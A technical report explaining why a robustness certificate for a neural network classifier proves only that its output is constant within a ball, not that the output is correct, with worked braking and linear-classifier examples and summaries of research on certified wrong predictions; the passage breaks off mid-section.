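# Why certified robustness of a neural network does not establish correctness of its outputs

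## What a robustness certificate states

Neural networks that classify images, sounds or sensor readings can change their answer when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Two research groups reported this independently in 2013 and 2014, and the altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. Researchers then proposed many training methods to prevent the effect. Most had no proof that they worked, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attacks later broke many of them.

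A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a given network produces the same output for every input within a stated distance of a chosen input. No attack confined to that distance can change the output, even one that nobody has invented yet. This makes certificates attractive for systems such as self-driving cars and medical image readers. But a certificate does not by itself prove that the output is correct.

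### Classifiers, distances and balls

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier is a function that takes such a list, computes a score for each possible class, and returns the class with the highest score as its label. In a neural network, this function is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. The most common choice for this simple function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights, after which the network is a fixed function f, and we can prove properties of it as we can for any other function.

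Saying that two images are close requires a measure of distance. For example, a patch of four pixels with brightness x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) might be changed to x′ = (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90). The differences are 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference, ignoring signs, which is 0.04 here. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 here.

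The ball of radius r centred on x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most r. The choice of distance changes which inputs fall inside, so a radius means little unless one knows which distance it uses. If every pixel of the patch changes by 0.04, the L-infinity distance is still 0.04 but the L2 distance rises to 0.08, so the new patch lies inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 and outside an L2 ball of the same radius. The gap widens for images with many pixels. An L2 radius of 0.3 on a 784-pixel image allows one pixel to change by 0.3, almost a third of the full brightness range, or all of them to change by about 0.011 each.

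### Local robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at x, with radius r, if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = f(x)

where the double bars stand for the chosen distance. A robustness certificate is a proof of this statement for one network, one centre and one radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built to be easy to certify, define robustness this way, and Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, use the same condition.

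The only label on the right-hand side is f(x), the network's own output at the centre. The formula contains no true label for x or any x′, so the statement can hold even where the constant output is wrong. This omission is also part of the property's appeal, because robustness can be defined using only the network and a distance. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that it would be hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network.

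Many researchers nonetheless put a label into the formula. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, require every input in the ball to receive the "true label" of the centre. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, speak of its "correct class". Usage can be loose even within a single paper: Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, list a correct class as part of each problem, then ask whether the network classifies every input in the ball identically to the centre. In experiments the label comes from the dataset. It is the recorded label, y, and the condition becomes

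for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = y.

Since x lies in its own ball, the second condition can hold only if f(x) = y. It is therefore the first condition plus a check that the network's output at x matches the recorded label. That label determines which answer the network must give, but somebody assigned it to x, and the formula extends it to every other input in the ball without anyone having looked at them.

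### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate takes one line of arithmetic. The classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant, and returns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Let w = (−2, 1, 2, 4) and b = −4.6. For the patch x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90),

w·x + b = −0.4 + 0.5 + 1.4 + 3.6 − 4.6 = 0.5

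so the label is A. A change of L2 length d can move the score by at most ‖w‖ times d, and ‖w‖ = √(4 + 1 + 4 + 16) = 5. To bring the score down to zero, the change needs a length of at least

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = 0.5 / 5 = 0.10.

Every patch closer than 0.10 keeps the label A. This bound is exact, because a step of length 0.10 straight towards the boundary leads to (0.24, 0.48, 0.66, 0.82), where the score is zero, and any further step in that direction gives B. Under the L-infinity distance, all four pixels can shift by t at once, which can lower the score by (2 + 1 + 2 + 4)t = 9t, so the radius is 0.5/9, or about 0.056.

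None of this arithmetic involved what the patch depicts.

### Certificates for networks

The same reasoning applies to networks. The margin is the gap between the winning class's score and another class's score. If the margin over every other class stays positive throughout the ball, the label cannot change. How fast the margin shrinks can be determined directly for a linear classifier but not for a network with many layers, and methods differ in how they handle this difficulty.

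One option is to build the network so that its sensitivity is known in advance. If a change of length d in the input never moves the vector of scores by more than L times d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. For the L2 distance, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the margin over the runner-up divided by (√2 × L). With L = 1 and a margin of 1.4, the radius is about 0.99. The method is fast because it needs only one run of the network, but a single constant for all inputs often overstates the sensitivity near a particular input.

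Bound propagation works on the ball itself. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the network could produce. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each number and loses information quickly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4, although y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. Now suppose the margin is y₁ + y₂ + 3. Its true minimum is 1, so the label is constant, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 and cannot prove this. Better versions, such as CROWN, express the bounds as linear functions of the original input, so x₂ cancels.

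Exact solving avoids the loss. A ReLU network is linear once it is known which of its ReLUs receive positive inputs and which receive negative ones, so a solver can treat each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice and search the combinations. Troxell and colleagues use this to compute exact radii. For each rival class, they find the smallest change to the input that raises the rival's score to the winner's level, then take the smallest of these changes over all rivals. But fifty undecided ReLUs already allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves all cases efficiently.

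The leading tools combine the two in a method called branch-and-bound. They try bound propagation first. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem, for instance into the cases where a certain ReLU is on or off, and bound each part again. Tools of this kind performed best in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proving the property and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. It could not settle some robustness questions about modest image networks within 1,000 seconds.

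A verification method is sound if the network is robust at every point the method certifies. A sound method is also complete if it always returns either a certificate or a counterexample. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. In the example above, it returns "unknown" even though the margin is always positive. Branch-and-bound is complete in principle, given unlimited time. Failure to certify a point is therefore no evidence that the network is fragile there if the method is incomplete or ran out of time.

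Randomized smoothing takes another route and changes the classifier. Given any network f, Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f on the noisy copy, and repeat; g(x) is the class that f returns most often. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class everywhere within L2 distance

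R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If all one knows is that p_A is at least 0.99, one sets p_B to 0.01, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The proof comes back to the linear case. Among all classifiers with the same vote shares, the one whose vote an attacker can flip with the smallest change is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to the change, and R is the distance at which even that one flips.

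Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. An unlucky sample can make this bound too high, but they limit the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the certified radius to just under 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class. The certificate applies to g and does not establish that the original network f is robust.

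### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers one ball, so researchers usually describe a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test points where the prediction matches the recorded label and has a certificate at a chosen radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. For scale, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 25 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 100 pixels.

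One can also count certificates alone, whatever the label. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports both figures, calling the first "verified robust accuracy" and the second the certified rate. Three of the test sets, with all figures in percent and before any allowance for rounding:

| Test set | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy |
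|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.74 | 95.40 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.141 | 57.74 | 46.12 | 35.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 0.1 | 71.91 | 82.88 | 62.69 |

On MNIST the two measures are nearly equal, because the network makes few errors. On HIGGS they differ by 20 percentage points. The certified rate there is also higher than the ordinary accuracy, which would be impossible if a certificate required the prediction to match the recorded label.

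A third figure is the share of certified points that are correct. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, a 2026 paper on networks that predict an angle, calls this conditional certified accuracy and counts a prediction as correct if it is within 10 degrees. The paper also reports absolute certified accuracy, which is the share of all test points that are both certified and correct. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, one older method certified very few points but was right on nearly all of them, with an absolute score of 2% and a conditional score near 100%. In Murray's HIGGS figures, the conditional share is 62.69/82.88, or about 76%.

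Papers do not always make clear which quantity they report. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the proportion of points for which a verifier proves robustness, and does not mention whether the prediction must be correct. This proportion is certified accuracy in the usual sense if the verifier's condition uses the recorded label, but it is the certified rate if the condition uses the network's prediction f(x).

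### False certificates

Separately, rounding errors and software faults can make a certificate false. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a network can behave differently from its idealised version depending on the hardware and the order of additions. Jin and colleagues exploited rounding to find label-changing inputs inside certified balls, with success rates of up to 15% on one digit-recognition network. Murray found no such failures for test images at standard radii on three normally trained networks. After altering the weights of one to magnify its rounding errors, Murray found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified images. Troxell and colleagues found a bug in a verifier by testing popular tools on problems with known answers, and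 Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one established tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Murray's method of bounding the rounding error over the whole ball is one remedy, but a repaired certificate still proves only that the output is constant. The rest of this report assumes that every certificate is true.

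## Two premises that lead from constant output to correct output

If a certificate is true, the network's output is constant over a ball. Concluding that this output is also correct throughout the ball requires two more premises: that the output is correct at the centre, and that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. Both premises refer to the ground truth, which is the correct answer for an input whether or not anyone has recorded it. Let c(x) be the ground truth at x and, as before, let f(x) be the network's output.

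### A braking example

When the input is a single number, we can check every input by hand. Suppose a car measures the distance to an obstacle in metres, and a network turns this number into "brake" or "do not brake". The ground truth is to brake at every distance below 30 m, but the network has learned to brake only below 27 m, so it is wrong from 27 m up to 30 m and right everywhere else. Nobody has such a formula for the ground truth in a real driving system, but we assume one here so that the errors are visible.

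In one dimension, the L2 and L-infinity distances are both the absolute difference between two numbers, and a ball is an interval. The network's output changes only at 27 m, so a certificate's radius can be as large as the distance from its centre to 27 m. At 31 m the radius is 4 m, and the certificate proves that the output is "do not brake" throughout (27, 35). The round brackets exclude the end points, which avoids special cases at exactly 30 m.

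### Three definitions of a successful attack

Suppose an attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x′. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on what one compares the new output with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The output differs from the network's own output at the original input.
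- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the right answer for the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output differs from the right answer for the new input.

Four moves in the braking example separate them:

| From x | To x′ | Output at x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 m | 28 m | do not brake | no | no | yes |
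| 31 m | 26 m | brake | yes | yes | no |
| 28 m | 26 m | brake | yes | no | no |
| 28 m | 29 m | do not brake | no | yes | yes |

When the input moves from 31 m to 28 m, the network keeps its answer when it should have changed it. When the input moves from 31 m to 26 m, the network correctly changes its answer, yet this counts as a successful attack under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Only the error-region definition measures error at x′, because it compares the output at x′ with the right answer at x′.

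A certificate rules out prediction change because it guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball, and prediction change means that this equality fails for some x′ in the ball. Certified accuracy is stricter because it requires f(x′) to equal the recorded label y. If y is the correct answer at the centre x, certified accuracy also rules out corrupted instances. It does not rule out points in the error region, where f(x′) ≠ c(x′), because the correct answer c(x′) may differ from y.

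This stricter check is also available only on test data. A new input that a car meets on the road has no recorded label, so a certificate computed there rules out only a change in the prediction. Brau and colleagues say of their own definition that if a network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. They add that certifying correctness would require access to the ground truth while the network is in use, and that no current method comes close to doing this.

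The corrupted-instance definition is reasonable when x′ is a damaged copy of x. Suppose an obstacle is 31 m away and a faulty sensor reports 28 m. The right action is the one for 31 m, and the network takes it. But an obstacle that really is 28 m away produces the same reading, and then the network should brake. The network receives only the reading, so it must give the same answer in both situations.

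The other reason for using prediction change and corrupted instance is that they are easier to evaluate. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball". Evaluating the corrupted-instance version at x requires only the network and the label of x, while the error-region version requires the right answer at points outside the dataset. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, use the corrupted-instance version because labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable. Diochnos and colleagues accept this difficulty but would still define robustness by the error region and treat the other two definitions as estimates of it.

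### How far the definitions diverge

Diochnos and colleagues tested whether the three definitions give similar numbers, using a problem simple enough for exact formulas. An input is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The correct answer is given by a monotone conjunction, meaning that it is "yes" only if every bit on a list of relevant bits is 1. The learned classifier is also a monotone conjunction, possibly with a different list. Robustness here is the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed.

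Let |f| and |c| be the lengths of the learned list and the true list, and let m be the smaller of the two. The paper proves the following:

- Under prediction change, robustness is exactly |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|).
- Under corrupted instance, it lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2.
- Under error region, it is infinite if the two lists are the same, since there is then no error to reach. Otherwise it lies between m/16 and m + 1.

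The definitions therefore diverge most when the learned list is long and the true list is short. This happened in the experiments, which used strings of 100 bits and averaged over 500 training runs for each length of the true list. One learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example with the answer "yes". If the true list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million has the answer "yes". A training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains such a string, so the learned list keeps all 100 bits. Robustness was about 50 bits under the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions, but about 10 bits under the error region definition.

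A random string has about 50 zeros, and the learned classifier answers "no" until an attacker has changed all of them to 1s. But only about 10 of those zeros are on the true list. Once the attacker has flipped those 10, the right answer is "yes", but the classifier still answers "no". A certificate at this string would be valid for a radius of 49 bits, even though the classifier makes errors within that radius, starting at a distance of 10 bits. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because the classifier is wrong on fewer than one random string in 10,000.

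The gap can also go the other way. For true lists of up to 8 bits, FIND-S recovered the truth exactly, so the learned classifier makes no errors and its error-region robustness is infinite. But if the list has 4 bits, an attacker can change the output by flipping about two bits on average, and the new output is always correct. With a second learning algorithm, which limited its own list to at most 8 bits, the three measures nearly agreed for true lists of 20 bits or more, because the learned list was then shorter than the true list. How well one definition approximates another therefore depends on the truth as well as the classifier.

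The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis on the theory of robust learning, compares the true monotone conjunction with a classifier that always answers "no", and lets the attacker flip one bit. If the conjunction contains three bits, then under the corrupted-instance definition the attack on the true function succeeds when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8, or when exactly one is 0, which has probability 3/8, for a total of 1/2. The attack on the constant classifier succeeds only when the right answer was "yes", which has probability 1/8. The constant classifier therefore scores better than the true function, and the thesis proves that this holds for a conjunction of any length.

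These results concern bit strings, where a single flip often changes the right answer, whereas a small change to a photograph usually does not. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the definitions coincide for images that look alike to people, provided the classifier is right on the originals. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, agree that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification, but warn that corrupted-instance attacks do not always produce a misclassified input. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the definition should include an assumption that is often true. There is some evidence that the assumption matters for images too. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, report that certified accuracy on a set of clothing images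 fell from 73.78% to 41.66% when they also checked the outputs at sampled neighbours against the neighbours' own labels.

### The argument and its proof

Let B be the ball of radius r around x. The argument from a certificate to correctness has three premises:

1. Constant output: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B.
2. Right centre: f(x) = c(x).
3. Truth proximity: c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in B.

The conclusion is that the network is correct over the region: f(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in B.

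Take any x′ in B. Constant output gives f(x′) = f(x), the right centre gives f(x) = c(x), and truth proximity gives c(x) = c(x′), so f(x′) = c(x′). Since x′ was arbitrary, the result holds for all of B.

The certificate proves that the output is constant, but not the other two premises. Diochnos and colleagues state that one must assume both correctness on the original inputs and what they call "truth proximity" for prediction change to capture the error region.

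No weaker assumption would suffice. Suppose that the output is constant on B and correct over all of B. Then the output is correct at the centre x, because x lies in B. For any x′ in B, we also have c(x′) = f(x′) = f(x) = c(x), which is truth proximity. Given a certificate, then, correctness over the ball is equivalent to the two remaining premises together, and anyone who claims correctness over the ball is committed to both, even if they don't state them.

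A network's output does not have to be constant to be correct. If the correct rule is to brake at distances below 30 m, a network that follows it exactly is right at every distance. But a verifier checking that network at 29 m with a radius of 2 m would report a counterexample such as 30.5 m, where the output changes because the correct answer changes.

When the output at the centre is checked against the recorded label, the right-centre premise becomes two premises: the output matches the label, f(x) = y, and the label is right, y = c(x). Certified accuracy tests the first and relies on the second, although datasets contain some wrong labels.

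The argument also applies to shares of a test set. Suppose that, of 1,000 certified points, 50 have a wrong output at the centre and 100 have a ball in which the right answer changes. The two groups may overlap, so between 850 and 900 of the balls are correct throughout. The error rate at the centres alone gives an upper limit on this share. In Murray's particle physics data, about 76% of the certified predictions matched the recorded label. If the labels are right, at most about 76% of the certified balls can be correct throughout, even if truth proximity never fails.

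### Why a certificate supplies neither premise

A proof of constant output does not depend on the ground truth, so it remains valid if the ground truth changes. For example, the certificate for "do not brake" on (27, 35) holds under any braking rule. If the right rule were to brake below 27 m, every output in the interval would be correct. If it were to brake below 100 m, every output would be wrong, including the one at the centre. If it is to brake below 30 m, the output at the centre is correct but truth proximity fails. The certificate therefore implies neither premise.

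Even with the truth fixed at 30 m, certificates for this one network cover all four combinations of the two premises:

| Centre | Certified interval | Output | Right centre? | Truth proximity? | Share of interval wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | (13, 27) | brake | yes | yes | none |
| 28.5 m | (27, 30) | do not brake | no | yes | all |
| 31 m | (27, 35) | do not brake | yes | no | 3/8 |
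| 29 m | (27, 31) | do not brake | no | no | 3/4 |

At 20 m both premises hold. The output is correct at the centre, and "brake" is the correct answer throughout the interval, so the network is correct over all of it.

Truth proximity holds at 28.5 m, since the correct output is "brake" everywhere between 27 m and 30 m. But the network outputs "do not brake" at 28.5 m, and the certificate guarantees the same wrong output across the whole interval. A smaller radius does not help, because the output at 28.5 m is still wrong.

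At 31 m the output is right and, if someone has labelled the point correctly, it counts towards certified accuracy at any radius below 4 m. Yet the car should brake in 3 m of the 8 m interval, between 27 m and 30 m. A radius of 1 m would solve the problem here, because the output is right throughout (30, 32). But choosing that radius requires already knowing that the right answer changes at 30 m. The certification method gives a radius of 4 m because that is the distance to the network's own boundary.

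The case at 29 m requires a mistake in the data. Suppose someone recorded the label "do not brake" for this distance. The network gives the same answer, so the point counts as both accurate and certified at any radius below 2 m. Both premises are false. The output is wrong from 27 m to 30 m, which is three quarters of the interval, and comparing the output with the label does not reveal the error because the label is wrong in the same way.

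A larger certified radius is also not a sign that the output is more likely to be right throughout the certified interval. Every "do not brake" certificate that runs to its full radius starts at 27 m, so each contains errors. At 100 m, for example, the certified interval is (27, 173), and the outputs between 27 m and 30 m are wrong.

### Limiting case: a constant network

A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, because f(x′) = f(x) for all x and x′. A network that never brakes would therefore receive a certificate at every distance and for every radius, while being wrong at every distance below 30 m. Wang and colleagues point out that a network which always makes the same incorrect prediction passes a test based on prediction change, and they compare outputs with the true label partly for this reason. Zhang and Sun leave pure consistency out of their study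 because a constant classifier achieves it even though its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. Certified accuracy does expose such a network, because it would be 10% at every radius with ten equally common classes and correct labels.

The converse also holds on a connected input space (one that is all in one piece), such as a range of distances or the set of all images with pixels between 0 and 1. A network that is robust at one fixed radius around every point of such a space must be constant. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by adding an output that marks inputs where the network cannot certify its answer. With this output and a radius of 2 m, the braking network would mark the distances from 25 m to 29 m, around its own boundary at 27 m. At 29.5 m it would still give a certified answer of "do not brake", which is wrong.

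### Limiting case: truth proximity everywhere

The same reasoning applies to the ground truth. If truth proximity held at a fixed radius r > 0 around every point of a connected input space, the whole space would have a single right answer.

To prove this, take any two inputs a and b, and assume first that the straight line between them stays inside the space, as it does for distances and for images. Place points along the line from a to b, each no more than r from the one before. Each point lies in the ball around the previous one, so by truth proximity the two have the same right answer. Applying this at every step gives c(a) = c(b). In the braking example with r = 2 m, 20 steps lead from 10 m to 50 m, so the right answer would have to be the same at both distances. But it is "brake" at 10 m and "do not brake" at 50 m, so truth proximity must fail at some step, which in this example is the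 step from 28 m to 30 m.

For a connected space of any other shape, let S be the set of points that can be reached from a in a finite number of steps of length at most r. Any point within r of a point in S is also in S, so every point outside S is more than r away from every point in S. If there were any points outside S, the space would split into two separate pieces, which is impossible for a connected space. So S is the whole space, and every point in it has the same right answer as a.

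In an appendix, Zhang and Sun sketch this argument against inferring that outputs are correct throughout the ball because they match a correct output at its centre. They argue that if this inference were always valid, every point in the space would have the same label and there would be nothing to classify.

Allowing a different radius at each point does not avoid the problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a classifier on a box of real-valued inputs is continuous only if it is constant. Continuity here means that every point has a ball around it, however small, on which the label does not change. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any non-trivial classifier on real-valued inputs has a point where it is not locally robust at any radius. Both results are about classifiers, but the proofs require only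 a function that takes at least two values, so they also hold for c. In the braking example, c is not locally robust at 30 m, since every interval around that point contains distances just below 30 m.

The chain argument proves only that truth proximity fails somewhere, not that it fails at most inputs. With a radius of 1 m, it fails only for centres within about 1 m of the true boundary. It may even hold at every input that occurs in practice, if there is a gap between the classes. Gourdeau and colleagues require that the sets of inputs of each class still not meet after each set is enlarged by the radius. If obstacles never appeared between 25 m and 35 m, truth proximity would hold at any radius below 5 m around every distance that did occur. There may well be such a gap between pictures of boats and pictures of dogs, but there is none in distances to an obstacle, because a car that drives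 towards one passes through every distance on the way.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore proposes requiring a constant output around x only as far as the label given by the best possible predictor stays constant. In the braking example, the required radius would be 1 m around a centre of 31 m and 10 m around a centre of 40 m. The paper acknowledges that one cannot straightforwardly estimate this requirement from data, because it depends on the best possible predictor.

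*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) also lists a definition under which only changes that preserve the true label count as attacks. An attacker starting at 31 m could then move to 30.5 m but not to 28 m. The error at 28 m would still count against the network for attacks that start at 26 m, where the right answer is also "brake". But deciding which moves to allow again requires knowing the right answer at x′.

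## Certificates for wrong predictions

The premise that the network is right at the certified point sometimes fails on ordinary data, and attackers can also make it fail deliberately.

### Labels in testing and in use

On a test set, certified errors are easy to remove, because certified accuracy leaves out every certificate whose prediction disagrees with the recorded label. One can also work out from Murray's figures how many certificates this check removes. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the certified rate and the certified accuracy means that 10.17% of the images were certified errors, which is about 24% of all the network's errors. The same arithmetic works for the other two test sets:

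| Test set | Correct predictions that had a certificate | Wrong predictions that had a certificate | Accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy on certified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 21% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 24% | 57.7% | 77.9% |
| HIGGS | 87% | 72% | 71.9% | 75.6% |

With no attacker involved, correct predictions had certificates more often than wrong ones on all three test sets. The difference was large for handwritten digits but small for particle physics data, where nearly three quarters of the wrong predictions had certificates.

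A deployed system has no labels for its inputs, so it cannot make this check. It can still compute certificates, and some methods are fast enough to do so for every new input. But right and wrong predictions receive the same kind of certificate. The formula that Brau and colleagues give for networks with a known Lipschitz constant uses the highest score, whichever class it belongs to. In randomized smoothing, a 99% vote for the wrong label gives the same radius as a 99% vote for the right one.

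For these two methods, the radius is an increasing function of the network's own confidence. Dividing every margin by the same constant preserves the order of the margins, and in smoothing (with p_B set to 1 − p_A, as is usual) the radius always rises with the winning class's share of the vote. The radius therefore provides no evidence of correctness beyond that in the margin or the vote. Exact solving and bound propagation add information about how the network behaves around the input, but that information still comes only from the network.

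### Which side of the boundary

Cullen and colleagues base a more general argument on this in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's predicted label changes. It does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

The linear classifier with weights (−2, 1, 2, 4) gives a patch with a score of 0.5 the label A and an L2 radius of 0.10. It gives a patch with a score of −0.5 the label B and the same radius. If both patches belong to class A, the second prediction is wrong, but the two certificates differ only in the label.

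Cullen and colleagues note that a certificate might bound the distance from an unaltered input to an adversarial one, from an adversarial input to one with a different wrong label, or from an adversarial input back to an unaltered one. They call this problem "detection without distinction", because both clean and attacked inputs can have certificates, so a certificate does not help to tell them apart. They also argue that the radius does not measure how much effort an attack would take, since attackers can use certificates to guide their search.

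However, a certificate of radius r at an altered input x′ does show that an attacker who started from an input with a different prediction must have moved it by more than r. If we knew that nobody could alter an input by more than r, and that the network was right on the original, the certificate would show that the attack had not changed the answer. Whether certificates protect a system in use therefore depends largely on whether something enforces that limit. The system receives only x′, so it cannot measure how far someone has moved the input.

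### Certified errors made on purpose

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) were the first to show that this matters in practice. They searched for natural-looking alterations, larger than an image's certified radius, that produced a wrong label with a large certificate. In one case, a smoothed classifier mislabelled an altered ImageNet photograph with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

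The averages are less one-sided. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger mean radii than the originals at all four noise levels tested, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the means were about equal at σ = 0.25 (0.31 against 0.30), but the altered images had smaller mean radii at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and σ = 1.0 (0.64 against 1.04). The paper's summary, that the altered images had larger radii on average, does not fit these last two results. To reduce computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, which may have reduced the radii.

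They found the same weakness in networks that use bound propagation, where the certificates do not depend on random sampling. With an L-infinity radius of 8/255, eight larger CIFAR-10 networks gave a correct, certified label to about 29% of the natural images on average, and a wrong, certified label to about 33% of the altered images.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, repeated the test on ImageNet with smaller alterations and stronger defences. They attacked three smoothed systems:

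- a single network of a common type, ResNet-50;
- an ensemble that averages the scores of three such networks;
- DensePure, which removes noise from the image with a generative model before a larger network classifies it.

For each combination of system and noise level, the experiments used 100 images that the system had classified correctly and certified, and limited the L2 length of each alteration to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. An alteration of length 4 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would shift each colour value by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than three brightness steps out of 255.

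At σ = 0.25, the attack made the ensemble mislabel nearly 100% of the images, while the older attack levelled off at about 40%. In a harder version, the attack had to make the system return and certify a particular wrong label chosen in advance. It succeeded for more than 80% of the images at the same noise level, compared with just over 20% for the older attack. Success rates fell at higher noise levels. The attack was least effective against DensePure, with success rates between 30% and 100% depending on the noise and the size of the alteration.

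For the single network, the radii of the mislabelled images were close to or above those of the originals. In two examples, alterations of length 4 and 6 raised the radius from 0.40 to 1.23 and from 0.58 to 1.23, respectively. For the ensemble, the radii of the mislabelled images were close to or above those of the originals at σ = 0.5, but below them at σ = 1.0.

Certification stopped some of these attempts. A smoothed classifier abstains if no class clearly wins the vote. When Vo and colleagues targeted a particular wrong label on the single network at σ = 0.5, it abstained on 84% of the images with alterations limited to length 2, and on 45% with a limit of 10. An input pushed only just over the boundary tends to have a weak vote and so gets no certificate, but pushing it further removes this weakness.

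It is less certain how visible the alterations are. Vo and colleagues asked paid volunteers which of two altered images looked more natural, and the volunteers preferred the new attack's images to the older attack's in 58% to 74% of cases. This did not test whether people could tell an altered image from its original.

Ghiasi and colleagues call the certified statement "still technically correct" after their attack, and Vo and colleagues write that their attack does not invalidate the certificates. Suppose one certificate guarantees the label A for every image within distance r₁ of the original, and another guarantees the label B for every image within distance r₂ of the altered image. No image can have both labels, so both certificates can be true only if the two images are at least r₁ + r₂ apart. In the first example from Vo and colleagues, r₁ + r₂ = 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 and the alteration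 had length 4, so both certificates can be true.

The same inequality implies that a larger certified radius forces an attacker to move the image further before getting any certified wrong label. But the larger change may still not be obvious to a person, and both papers advise caution in treating a certificate as a sign that a label is correct.

### Certification and accuracy on familiar data

These attacks search for the worst case. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) instead studied how well certificates separate right from wrong predictions on ordinary inputs. To reflect a system in use, they certified each network's own prediction and used the labels only afterwards, to count errors.

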